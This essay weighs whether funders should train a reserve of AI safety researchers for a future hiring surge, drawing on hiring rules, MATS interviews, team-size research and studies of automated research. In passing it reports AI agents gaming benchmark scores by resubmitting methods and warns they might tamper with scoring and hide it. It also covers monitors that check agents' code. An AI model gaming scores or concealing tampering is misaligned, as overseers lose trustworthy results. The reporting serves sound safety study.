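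Conflict-of-interest rules are a further obstacle for people from AI companies, because many own shares in their employer and few would sell them for a few weeks of public service. Only US citizens can hold a security clearance, and most people in the United States with doctoral-level AI training were born abroad. Some agencies reject applicants for past drug use that others would overlook.

Fellowship graduates without jobs avoid a few of these problems, as they usually have no company shares and no employer who could refuse to release them. But this helps them little, because the quicker routes into temporary government work are mostly meant for people who already have a job or a reputation. The table lists the three routes that the Institute for Law & AI considers most useful. The last column applies the institute's description of each route to a graduate in an idle reserve.

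| Route | Main restrictions | Open to an idle reserve member? |
|---|---|---|
| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The person must have worked for at least 90 days at a university, non-profit or federally funded research centre | No |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Cannot do regular employees' work or fill staff shortages; pay stops at about $163,000 a year | Only if an agency accepts the graduate as an expert |
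| Schedule A appointment | The government pays the full salary on its standard scale; some versions have short time limits | Yes, in principle |

The 90-day rule also gives working reserves a legal advantage over idle ones. An agency can take on loan a graduate who has spent three months at a non-profit, but not an equally able one who has been studying alone.

The reserve corps is designed to get most hiring and clearance delays out of the way in advance. A permanent office would run it and hold the joint exercises, perhaps twice a year and alongside large AI conferences. Members would be Special Government Employees, who have somewhat lighter conflict-of-interest rules and can normally serve at most 130 days a year. Their usual employers could top up their government pay. The proposal lists four possible homes for the corps: the White House, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland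 Security and NIST. Several researchers at leading AI companies said they would be less likely to join if Homeland Security ran it.

Preparing an existing expert in this way can be cheap. A first Top Secret clearance costs the government upwards of $5,000, about a tenth of the invented $50,000 training cost in the model, though the office and the exercises would add to the bill. For a crisis that lasts days or weeks, clearing someone who already knows how to investigate a misbehaving AI model seems better value than training a beginner.

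One weak point in the plan is that in an emergency involving a leading company's model, the company and the government would want the same specialists at the same time. The authors expect some employers to resist lending people when they are most valuable. If 50 evaluators did go to Washington, newcomers in the reserve could take over some of their routine work. The newcomers would need to know that work already, since the evaluators might be back within a month. The authors also note that the United States once set up a standby reserve of business executives for national emergencies and never activated it.

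A slower expansion of government work would give the field more warning. Obernolte's bill passed its committee in June 2026, and the centre's budget was still $10 million in November. Even if Congress had approved the money then, agencies would have needed months to fill the posts, long enough for many people to complete a fellowship. In the model's terms, funders' warning would be nearly as long as the training lead time, so training early would lose most of its advantage, except for research leads and others who take years to train.

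### Could a wave of donations create jobs faster?

Philanthropic money can move faster than public money, because a foundation can approve a grant without waiting for Congress or security clearances. A reserve would therefore be most useful if the surge came from donations, such as the large ones that the commenter on Bergal's essay expects from people connected with Anthropic. If a junior researcher costs an employer $200,000 a year in total (an invented figure), even an extra $100 million a year would pay for 500 of them. At its recent rate of growth, a field of 1,000 adds about 500 jobs a year, so the extra money would roughly double hiring.

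It's plausible that Anthropic's staff and early investors will provide the money. They own shares in a very valuable company, and concern about AI safety is presumably more common among them than among shareholders elsewhere. But while a company is private, its shareholders usually can't sell until it lists on the stock market or arranges a sale. They then have to decide to give the proceeds away, and to AI safety instead of some other cause. Many donors put money into a charitable fund first and take years to decide where it should go. A slump in AI investment could also wipe out much of the shares' value before anyone has donated it.

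Funders also need staff to judge projects. Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving has 11 people, a third of the organisation's AI grantmaking staff, and in 2025 it granted nearly $14 million per team member. At that rate, granting another $500 million a year would require more than 35 additional grantmakers, which is more than Coefficient Giving now has for all its AI work. Funders could avoid this by making larger grants to organisations they already trust, but those organisations would then need managers for the people they hired, and employers already struggle to find managers.

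Whether training should start immediately, as the commenter argues, depends on which people would be scarce when hiring surges. Another participant says much current training is already shifting towards policy researchers, operations staff, middle managers, recruiters and communications people. New donors would probably first fund people who can found or run an organisation. These people would hire juniors some months later, once they had a plan and someone to supervise the new hires.

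News of a listing or a large share sale also tends to come out well before the shareholders have cash to donate, so fellowships could expand when the news comes out. The field would still be unprepared if the donations came all at once, or if funders had closed the programmes in the meantime, but neither risk justifies training several years' worth of spare graduates.

For the next two years, the invented example's 0.3 looks too high as the chance of a jump in government posts for newly trained people. It also looks too high for AI companies, if other companies can redeploy their engineers as Anthropic did. A funder who wants to keep that figure has to base it mainly on donor-funded hiring. Evidence that several non-profits with money in the bank and supervisors in place were advertising junior posts and couldn't fill them would support it, but the current shortage is of experienced people.

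## Will automated research need more human overseers or fewer?

A surge might not need new money from governments or donors. If AI systems produce far more research than the present staff can direct and check, employers could spend less on doing research and more on overseeing it. But employers could also need fewer overseers, if each one handles many more projects and AI systems do much of the checking.

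According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Whether automated research creates jobs for overseers depends on how human work and AI work combine.

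### Does AI add to human research or multiply it?

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel compared two simple models in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025). In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research. Humans do some of it, AI systems do a growing share, and only the total matters. In the multiplicative model, human experts become managers of AI "grad students", and progress depends on how well the managers direct the work and judge the results. Anything that improves the managers' understanding makes all the AI labour more useful.

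Suppose ten researchers supply 100 of the 1,000 units of research a field produces. In the additive model, AI systems supply the other 900, while in the multiplicative model they turn each human unit into ten. The table shows what happens when the human team changes (the numbers are invented).

| Change to the human team | Additive total | Multiplicative total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
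| Ten more researchers, just as good | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| Ten newcomers who supply 2 units each | 1,020 | 1,200 |
| Ten newcomers who each do 1 unit of damage | 990 | 900 |

Doubling the human contribution adds 10% in the first model and 100% in the second, multiplicative model. Human skill is therefore very valuable in crunch time under the multiplicative model, and Gietelink Oldenziel concludes that research experience gained today could be worth ten times as much then.

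The last row matters because a newcomer can make things worse. One person in the discussion said that language models multiply competence, and that some people's competence is negative. This person could get useful answers only on subjects they already almost understood, because the models usually gave several convincing wrong answers before a right one. Someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones will pass the wrong ones on, and will pass on more of them if the AI system is more productive.

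The second model multiplies understanding, so the field could get the same 2,000 units by doubling the understanding of the ten researchers it already has. It therefore doesn't show that the field needs more people.

Another respondent doubted that expert supervision would be the bottleneck for long. A researcher who wants AI systems to solve a particular problem in crunch time could study that problem now, to be a better supervisor later, or could work on *scalable oversight*. This means methods that help people supervise AI systems whose work they couldn't reliably check unaided, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning or having two models debate. The respondent expected work on scalable oversight to help more, because the lasting obstacle would be that nobody could safely use the most powerful models. Better oversight methods would also help with other researchers' problems.

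Gietelink Oldenziel's defenders might say that this only moves the need for expertise elsewhere, and the rest of the exchange roughly followed that argument. An objector asked how anyone could show that a new method allows a stronger model "for the same risk" when experts' estimates of catastrophe range from 0.0001% to 99%. The respondent answered that it would be enough for a company's safety team to be equally worried by two deployment plans. The comparison would then be only as reliable as the team's judgement.

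Whether better methods reduce the need for overseers depends on how fast the volume of research grows. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 results a month and the staff can check 100. Doubling the staff doubles the number of results the field can use. If instead a new method can reliably settle 95% of results automatically, people need to check only 50, and half the staff have nothing to do. If the volume then rises to 4,000 a month, people need to check 200, twice as many as the staff can handle.

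### Would crunch time make researchers' hours scarce?

A related argument is that experts' time is enormously valuable. In one version, about 90% of the safety work that matters happens between when a company finishes training the first model that could cause a catastrophe and when it starts using that model internally. Each day of delay might cost the company a billion dollars in revenue while rivals catch up, and the company might have far fewer safety researchers than the whole field has now. So it would be worth spending months beforehand to save days, or even hours, during that period.

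The billion dollars is a guess, but it shows why it could be worth spending many researcher-days now to save one day later. If ten researchers spend three months (about 650 working days in total) on something that later saves a single day, each of their days was worth about $1.5 million to the company.

On this view, today's experiments are worth doing even though they are poor stand-ins for the real thing. They give a rough idea of which techniques to try first, produce reusable software, and show who is good at what. But an idle reserve doesn't provide these benefits, because its members aren't doing research now.

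The shortage would also be mostly inside the company. As with Cook and Corlouer's half-year fire alarm, a larger reserve would help only if the company let its members in, and the company would have little time to vet them.

Early practice might matter more for learning to work with automated systems. In one optimistic estimate from the same discussions, AI makes research three times as fast for a year, then ten times as fast for another year. That would add eleven years' worth of progress, but delays in fitting the systems into real projects and the difficulty of speeding up safety work might waste half of it. People who already ran such projects could presumably prevent some of that loss, while a fellowship graduate who last used these tools two years earlier might not.

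One critic thought that weak early experiments could do harm. A perfectly rational researcher can't lose by seeing an uninformative result, because they will give it almost no weight. Real people give it too much, and may go into crunch time with confident, wrong ideas about how dangerous models behave. The argument's author conceded this, and added that experienced researchers are good at not reading too much into the numbers while junior ones tend to take them at face value. (The critic suspected that the experienced ones do it too.)

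That concession weakens the case for a reserve of junior researchers, who would learn from experiments on today's models and then spend years away from the people who might correct them. Another objection was that there may be no clear crunch time. If a company keeps adding and swapping components, the system could become dangerous some time before anyone notices, and nobody would know when to call up the reserve.

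### Could beginners fall behind for good?

One reader of Bergal's essay expects half of next year's newcomers to lag permanently behind AI systems. In this reader's view, newcomers get better at research every year, but so do the systems, and someone who starts too late never catches up. The reader offered no calculation for the figure of one half, so it is best treated as an informed guess.

In the earlier model, the guess could leave the cost of a researcher-year unchanged. In the invented example with 748 people absorbed, a researcher-year costs about $318,000. If half of those people turn out to be useless, the cost doubles to $637,000. But people who start training only when the surge begins would be even further behind. If none of them ever became useful, the reserve's head start would last for the whole crunch instead of one year. In a two-year crunch, that would double the gain and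 bring the cost back to $318,000.

So the strongest argument against training beginners is also an argument against waiting to train them, provided the reserve keeps working in the meantime.

One reply to the reader was that training programmes attract very able people who will already be using AI models to improve their own work. The reader agreed that five years' experience isn't necessary, but thought some minimum knowledge of AI safety soon would be, because without it a person whose job is managing AI agents does nothing that another agent couldn't do.

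The other reply was that newcomers do most of their good outside research. The reader objected that people who can't contribute to research would struggle to find mentors and collaborators, since nobody would gain from working with them. The other side couldn't see why this would stop someone from advising policymakers or writing for the public, and the reader accepted that the argument applies much less to that kind of work.

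Someone who is worse than an AI system at research may still be useful as its overseer, because people can often recognise a bad experiment that they couldn't have improved on. Evidence might settle how often they can do this and how much training it takes.

### Each researcher now oversees more agents

Before June 2026, all the agents in OpenAI's research organisation together ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. To keep the old ratio of people to agents, the company would have needed more than three times as many researchers. Its existing staff simply oversaw more. (This is running time, and an agent can run all night without producing anything useful.)

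The agents still need human help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to review their tasks, and grouped them by how long a person would have taken. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, which could be anything from a one-line reminder to an hour of redirection. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome couldn't be established, and these are probably the hardest to oversee.

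High-level planning is the smallest part of the agents' work and makes up a minimal share of their output. They do much of the support work that used to take up other people's time. Several OpenAI teams had held office hours to help colleagues fix their experiments, and attendance fell so far in 2026 that one team stopped holding them.

Beginners may find it harder to get the experience that employers want. The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* reports that Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks, and that human internships there are likely to be scarce. One researcher's preference isn't a hiring policy, but internships are a common way to gain that experience.

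At Anthropic, the shortage has appeared in code review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review as the new constraint, and the company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, by which the slower steps of a process limit its overall speed when one step is sped up. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 50 for writing code, 10 for reviewing it and 40 for everything else. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, cutting it to five days, the project takes 55 days. The whole project is then only about 1.8 times as fast, and review's share of the time has risen from 10% to 18%.

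Anthropic's estimate is close to that. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a large majority of the company's new production code, and that Anthropic thinks AI has made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Such company figures warrant some caution. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and question framing.

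A company with a review bottleneck may not need to hire more overseers, although the bottleneck looks like the start of demand for them. The people best placed to review the company's code already work on it, and the company can also have AI systems do more of the reviewing. The Decoder reports that Anthropic believes it is heading for a future in which people keep control of the direction of research and a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Such a company would have a huge amount of work to oversee, but still only 100 people to oversee it.

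### Where agents can keep score, they hardly need direction

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well AI agents can do one kind of safety research without people. They chose ten known faults in language models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes, saw the score on several benchmarks and tried again. The agents never saw the test questions, and the study used a separate benchmark that they didn't know about to check whether the improvement was real. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on that hidden benchmark.

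For comparison, the team asked 28 human researchers for ideas. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents cost roughly $130 for that time, at about $4 an hour each, excluding the computers that did the training. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

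The contest favored the agents, because their figure is the best of about 150 attempts, while the humans submitted an idea and never saw how it scored. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison.

A second experiment in the same work is more relevant to overseers. The team started 30 new runs from a human researcher's idea and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so these agents got no detectable benefit from direction by people with a couple of years' experience, which is more than most fellowship graduates have. That result is closer to the additive model than the multiplicative one in the table of invented numbers, with a human contribution near zero.

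Both groups of agents began with a survey of what human researchers had published. When the team removed that survey from a run on flattery, the agents closed 21% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29%, though this was a single run.

People also did a lot of work before any agent started. They picked the faults, chose and validated the benchmarks, and decided what would count as cheating. The agents can't optimise against a fault that nobody has learned to measure. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

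Much of the checking was also automated. One monitoring model read the agents' code before each run. Another looked for cheating afterwards and found 39 cases in 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a lucky score. The team warns that agents that push harder for a high score might tamper with the scoring and hide it better.

### Open-ended research still needs someone who can judge it

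Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a harder kind of task: the research questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days for each question, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for the conference.

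They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the results came in, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

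The agents' judgement was much worse. The one studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Their own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking their studies.

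Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had their own preferred approach to each question. A third run with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different company, had nearly all the same problems, so they probably weren't specific to Claude. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better.

Together, the two studies suggest that the need for overseers depends on whether anyone can score the work. Agents can do without a researcher's guidance when there are good benchmarks, but otherwise they can spend a week and thousands of dollars on a study that someone with better judgement would have stopped on the first day. An overseer who could reliably stop such studies that early would be very valuable, as the multiplicative model predicts.

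### How expert does an overseer have to be?

The graders in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had spent months on the same questions, and grading took days. If oversight always requires that, a reserve of fellowship graduates won't help. But some faults were easy to see. Both papers broke the conference's page limit, and one had no figures in its main text. A careful master's student might also have noticed that the agent had picked its test cases by hand. It would probably take more experience to say which of a dozen weaknesses was fatal, and still more to suggest a better study.

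That suggests a possible job for juniors. If a laboratory's agents write 300 papers a month and an expert needs three days to judge each one, the laboratory needs 45 full-time experts. If juniors could spend half a day on each paper and correctly discard 80% of them, eight juniors and nine experts would be enough.

The first pass that juniors can do is also the part of the job that AI reviewers are closest to doing. The AI reviewers in the study found many of the same weaknesses as the human experts, but the serious ones were hard to pick out among the minor complaints. One outside review tool recommended accepting early drafts. Both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the stricter reviewers could recognise a good one.

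Juniors might also check research by rerunning a published study to see whether the result holds up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which models must reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

The best evidence on skill level is about programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people worked with Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude used the transcripts to rate each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale. Evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests, confirmed success in 15% of novices' sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users at the intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code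 19% of the time, compared with 5 to 7% for the others.

Most of the benefit therefore came from competence, and mastery added little. This is encouraging for fellowships, which can plausibly take someone from novice to intermediate in one area of safety research.

The same data offer a rough test of the multiplicative model. An expert's instruction produced about five times as much text from Claude as a novice's. After Anthropic allowed for differences in the type and value of the work, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the scale added only 13%. Four steps make about 60%, which is a real multiplier but a modest one. (More text isn't necessarily better work, either.)

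Applying these results to research oversight has two problems. Claude judged expertise partly by who corrected whom, so a session that went well for other reasons may have made its user look more expert. The more serious problem is that code usually comes with tests, so an intermediate user can see that a program fails, while a flawed safety study may look convincing.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the normal situation in alignment research. Nobody can safely release a dangerous model to see what it does, so researchers have to judge how much indirect evidence proves, and even experts make systematic mistakes in such judgments. Training an AI system to win human approval removes only the errors people notice. The system may also make mistakes that no human colleague would, so reviewers don't look for them. In one of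 the paper's examples, an agent names the file for a scheming test "scheming_test.py", which could alert the model that it is being tested.

Hiring more reviewers helps only if they miss different things. Suppose each reviewer has a 50% chance of missing a certain error. If ten reviewers have unrelated blind spots, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. If they all learned the same methods and share the same blind spot, the chance is still 50%. A large reserve trained in a handful of similar fellowships could be closer to the second case, adding hours of review but perhaps not much protection against missed errors.

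Nobody seems to have run the most useful experiment, which would give the same AI-written safety research to recent graduates, experienced researchers and specialists, and count the planted errors each group finds. Bowkis and colleagues propose something similar, using tasks that only specialists can judge and treating their verdict as the right answer, to see how much different oversight methods help non-specialists. The result would matter a lot for the reserve, because if graduates with good tools caught most of what specialists catch, a wave of automated research could employ hundreds of graduates.

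Time may be short for any such wave. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Someone who starts a fellowship in early 2027 and needs a year to become useful would be ready just as OpenAI hopes to need less of that work from people. OpenAI may miss its target, and Bowkis and colleagues expect people to keep evaluating results and allocating resources even when agents do most of the research. They compare that role to that of a funding body assessing the work it has paid for, which usually requires experience.

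Automation therefore makes a surge in demand more likely mainly for people who can build a good evaluation or recognise an unsound conclusion, some of whom could be fairly junior. It probably makes a surge less likely for graduates whose main skill is running experiments that someone else designed.

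## Could organisations absorb a large group of newly trained people?

Anyone hired in a surge needs a supervisor, at least at first, which limits absorptive capacity (*A* in the model). The values used for *A* so far, 200 and 1,000, were only illustrations.

The best evidence on what limits *A* comes from 23 interviews that MATS held in late 2025. The interviewees were typically founders, hiring managers, or leaders of teams or programmes. Their organisations, which MATS chose using its own knowledge of the field, included AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, government bodies and funders. John Teichman conducted and analysed all the interviews, and he calls the result a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Fewer of the interviews concerned governance, so the evidence is weaker there.

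The main finding is a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. Even when there is money for new posts, each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers. Employers therefore look for people who can choose their own research direction and contribute straight away. They have little room for hiring mistakes, so they rely most on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation, and less on credentials, interviews or even publications. This finding is easier to believe because it comes from a training programme, which has no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard its graduates are to place.

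There was an exception. Some larger organisations clearly had room for more people, but internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring.

The interviewees' organisations also expect to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years of the interviews, between late 2027 and late 2030, as AI takes over more of the routine running of experiments. Someone who trains now for a surge in 2028 could arrive just as junior jobs begin to disappear. It is unclear how much to trust this forecast. A reader who asked how MATS's similar report from 2024 had held up was told that nobody had formally checked its predictions, though they seemed to have been roughly right.

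*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches the same conclusion about supervisors, but it relies heavily on material from MATS, including Teichman's study, so it is hardly independent confirmation. It adds that research managers are particularly hard to find, although a good one needn't be a great researcher. Security specialists are scarce too, and nearly half of the AI company vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board called for information security skills. The review also describes a shortage of experienced operations staff, based partly on its author's five unpublished interviews. An organisation without a good head of operations may be unable to hire several researchers it could otherwise use.

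Few recent fellowship graduates could fill any of these posts. A reserve of such graduates would not reduce the shortages, which determine how many reserve members organisations can hire.

### A hundred supervisors

Suppose the field has 100 people who can supervise, and each can take on two newcomers a year. Employers can then absorb 200 people in the first year of a surge. Enlarging the reserve from 300 people to 3,000 would add nothing to that year's work and would raise the number left waiting from 100 to 2,800.

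This assumes that a newcomer can work independently after a year. If newcomers need two years of supervision, the first 200 still take up all the supervisors' time in the second year, so nobody else can start.

Some newcomers will eventually become supervisors. The table shows how many people employers could take on each year if none of them did, and if one in ten or one in four did after two years. It assumes that no supervisors leave.

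| Year of the surge | None become supervisors | One in ten | One in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 240 | 300 |
| 4 | 200 | 280 | 400 |
| 5 | 200 | 328 | 550 |

Promotion to supervisor makes a big difference in a long surge. Employers would need 15 years to take on all 3,000 people if nobody were promoted, but would finish in the seventh year if one in four were. In a two-year crunch, they would take on 400 people whatever the promotion rate.

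The ratio of two newcomers per supervisor is invented but not absurd. MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. The *Summer 2022* cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, or about 4.4 per mentor. The number of mentors grew about fourteenfold in those four years, while the number of fellows roughly quadrupled. Many researchers seem willing to supervise one person for a summer. Managing an employee for a year is a much bigger commitment, and we can't tell from the ratio how many of the 100 mentors would take it on.

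### Does adding people slow a project down?

Newcomers also take up the time of people already doing useful work. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the engineer Fred Brooks wrote that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", a rule known as Brooks's law. New people have to learn the project, usually from the busiest colleagues. They also add to the number of people who need to keep each other informed. Doubling a team from 10 to 20 raises the number of possible pairs of colleagues from 45 to 190. Some tasks can't be divided among more people.

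Suppose a team of ten has ten weeks of work left and hires five more people. For the first eight weeks, each newcomer produces nothing and takes up half of one colleague's time, so the team gets through 60 person-weeks of work instead of 80. The remaining 40 take all 15 people a little under three weeks, and the project ends a few days later than it would have without the new staff. The hires save time only if the original team has more than 12 weeks of work left. With six months left, they would bring the end forward by nearly five weeks.

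A reserve member who has finished a fellowship still has to learn the employer's project. If that took a year instead of eight weeks, the break-even point would be 18 months. Over a two-year crunch, the five hires would together add only two and a half researcher-years.

Brooks himself called his law an outrageous oversimplification, and an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM (2019) argues that it is more a description of bad management than a law. The data mostly suggest that larger teams produce less per person but more in total. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) studied 201 open-source software projects with more than 100,000 developers between them. After adjusting for how much developers worked on each other's code, doubling a team's size was associated with a 22 to 30% fall in output per member, so the doubled team would still produce 40 to 56%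 more in total.

Other researchers have found that output per person rises with team size. Gote and colleagues suspect that those studies included too many small projects, where growth also brings more collaboration. Their own study is a limited guide to a hiring surge because it compares teams of different sizes, mostly doesn't examine how quickly they grew, and measures output by changes to code.

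For AI safety, the effect on quality may matter more than delay. *An Empirical Examination of Brooks' Law*, which draws on the records of its publisher, the software-estimation company QSM, found that projects with large teams did not take notably longer than average. On large projects, heavy staffing affected quality and cost more than duration. Flaws in a safety study are harder to spot than bugs in a program, particularly if the people who would catch them are busy training newcomers.

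Spreading supervisors more thinly may also drive people out. A study of 309,654 scientists in physics, chemistry and neuroscience found that those who trained in big groups were more likely to leave academia than those who trained in small ones (Physics World, *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia*). The published paper's title, as given by the University of Copenhagen (2025), describes mentees as people who "thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups". Big groups might help those who stay, or might attract stronger students. Either way, a laboratory that doubled its intake of juniors might keep fewer of them than it hoped.

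### How fast have safety organisations grown?

Past growth gives a rough floor for *A*, since employers absorbed the people they hired. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 600 full-time staff at technical AI safety organisations and estimates that this number has been growing by 21% a year. Another year at that rate would add about 127 people. The 21% rate is less than half the rate that 80,000 Hours' figures imply for the whole field, and both estimates are shaky. The analysis used an AI search tool to find organisations and then estimated staff numbers from their websites. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said that the center had about 18 staff, rather than the 10 listed, and that many Chinese groups were missing.

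Some teams have grown far faster. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that Longview Philanthropy, a funder, went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and that Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled. If every technical organisation tripled in a year, they would take on about 1,200 people, and all 748 reachable members of the example's reserve would find work.

It seems very unlikely that organisations could absorb a large group of newly trained people. A team of four can seat every newcomer next to someone who knows the job, and can recruit experienced people from elsewhere in the field. If all the organisations tried to triple at once, they would compete for the same experienced people. The review's guess is that even these two funders couldn't have grown much faster without losing quality. Redwood Research tried to expand fairly quickly in its early years and later decided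 to shrink.

So 127 is probably too low for a well-funded surge, and 1,200 is probably too high. The model's figure of 200 looks cautious but reasonable for the first year. A funder who wants to plan for 1,000 would need to explain where the supervisors will come from.

### Trainees become supervisors by having jobs

A proponent of the surge-reserve argument can reply that future supervisors can only come from the people being trained now. If the field trains fewer people now because supervisors are scarce, it will have even fewer supervisors later.

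Some trainees soon become mentors themselves. Nina Panickssery was a MATS fellow in the summer of 2023, joined Anthropic, and has since mentored several groups of newcomers, according to MATS. Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo Research, is now a MATS mentor too. These are success stories that a training programme chose to publish, so they show that people can become mentors within two or three years, but not how often they do.

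Both of them learned to supervise while working in the field. Someone in an idle reserve gets no such practice and would be no closer to running a team after three years. The reply is therefore a good argument for hiring more juniors before a surge, or for a working reserve whose members manage technical staff elsewhere. If employers took on an extra 40 people two years early and a quarter of them became supervisors, there would be room for 20 more newcomers in each year of the surge.

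Those 40 people would need supervision in the meantime. The large organisations with spare capacity but a cap on headcount are the obvious place for them, and raising that cap could do more for *A* than another round of fellowships.

### Could new organisations make room?

Marius Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) argues that the field should found more organisations to employ its unused talent. Hobbhahn had just started Apollo and admits to being biased. Hobbhahn estimated that there were between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The lower figure counts people who could do useful work within a month of being hired, and the higher one includes those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. Hobbhahn had no solid method for either figure and relied on impressions of who was being turned away from jobs and programmes.

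The essay addresses the objection that mentors are the bottleneck. Every senior researcher was once a junior, and some newcomers to AI safety have already managed people in other industries. Many potential mentors work at big AI companies, where supervising many beginners isn't very attractive. New organisations would give more people the chance to learn. If half of them failed, little would be lost, because most of their staff would otherwise have had no safety job and might have worked on making AI more capable.

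I think this argument has a gap, because most of the people in the higher estimate need the mentoring that is scarce.

 

Hobbhahn's reply would presumably be that people can learn to mentor by trying it, which is plausible but slow.

Ajeya Cotra was then the only person at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) who focused mainly on funding technical safety research. In response to the essay, she wrote that new organisations often brought complications, particularly when their founders were young and inexperienced. Open Philanthropy therefore set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organisation than for paying the same person to retrain. It also lacked the staff to assess many proposals for new organisations. Another reader had asked existing organisations why they didn't hire more people, and came away thinking that growth was much harder than it looked, because large groups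 are harder to manage and slower to change direction.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 70 technical organisations and research groups, 20 of them founded in 2024 or 2025. Together, those 20 had only about 107 staff in September 2025, fewer than the number of people who now finish research fellowships in a month. Twelve of the 20 had three people or fewer, while two interpretability organisations, Goodfire and Transluce, had 44 of the 107 staff between them. Apollo, which was about two years old, had 19.

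Founding organisations adds capacity, but mostly in small amounts and over several years. A typical organisation founded during a two-year crunch would still be tiny when the crunch ended. More money might speed this up, but research on ordinary companies gives some reason for caution. *When do startups scale?* (Lee and Kim, 2024) used job advertisements to estimate when startups began to expand, and found that early expanders were more likely to fail. Knowledge at Wharton puts the increase at 20 to 40% for those that expanded within 6 to 12 months of being founded. Those companies were committing to a product before they knew whether customers wanted it. A safety organisation that hires 20 juniors before it has a research plan might make a similar mistake, but the comparison is loose.

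Training can help here by producing founders. MATS reports that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded an organisation or research team, and it quotes Hobbhahn as saying that Apollo almost certainly wouldn't exist without the programme. A graduate who started an organisation the size of Apollo would create places for 18 colleagues. In autumn 2026, MATS added a track for people who want to found organisations or build the field (MATS, 2026).

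Founders also need operations staff. Before starting Apollo, Hobbhahn worried about finding them, but then found plenty of good people looking for such work. The 2026 review, however, describes senior operations staff as scarce. Both may be right, since a group of five needs someone to handle contracts and payroll, while an organisation trying to double in size needs someone who has managed that kind of growth before.

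### A lower bar, and more help from AI

Employers might become less selective in a crisis. Hobbhahn points out that most industries accept that new employees will contribute little for the first couple of months, while AI safety organisations have been able to hire people who are useful from the first day. That suggests some of today's selectivity is a choice, and larger organisations could lift their headcount limits very quickly if their leaders were frightened enough.

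But lowering the hiring bar doesn't increase the number of supervisors. Suppose each of the 100 supervisors takes four newcomers instead of two, and each newcomer gets half the attention and achieves 60% as much. The 400 newcomers then do the work of 240, which is 20% more than the original 200 did, for twice the salary bill. That doesn't count the research their supervisors no longer have time for. A lower bar would also let in people from outside the reserve, such as experienced machine-learning engineers who need less supervision. There is no good example yet of a safety employer reacting to a crisis by hiring beginners, and Anthropic moved its existing engineers instead in April 2026.

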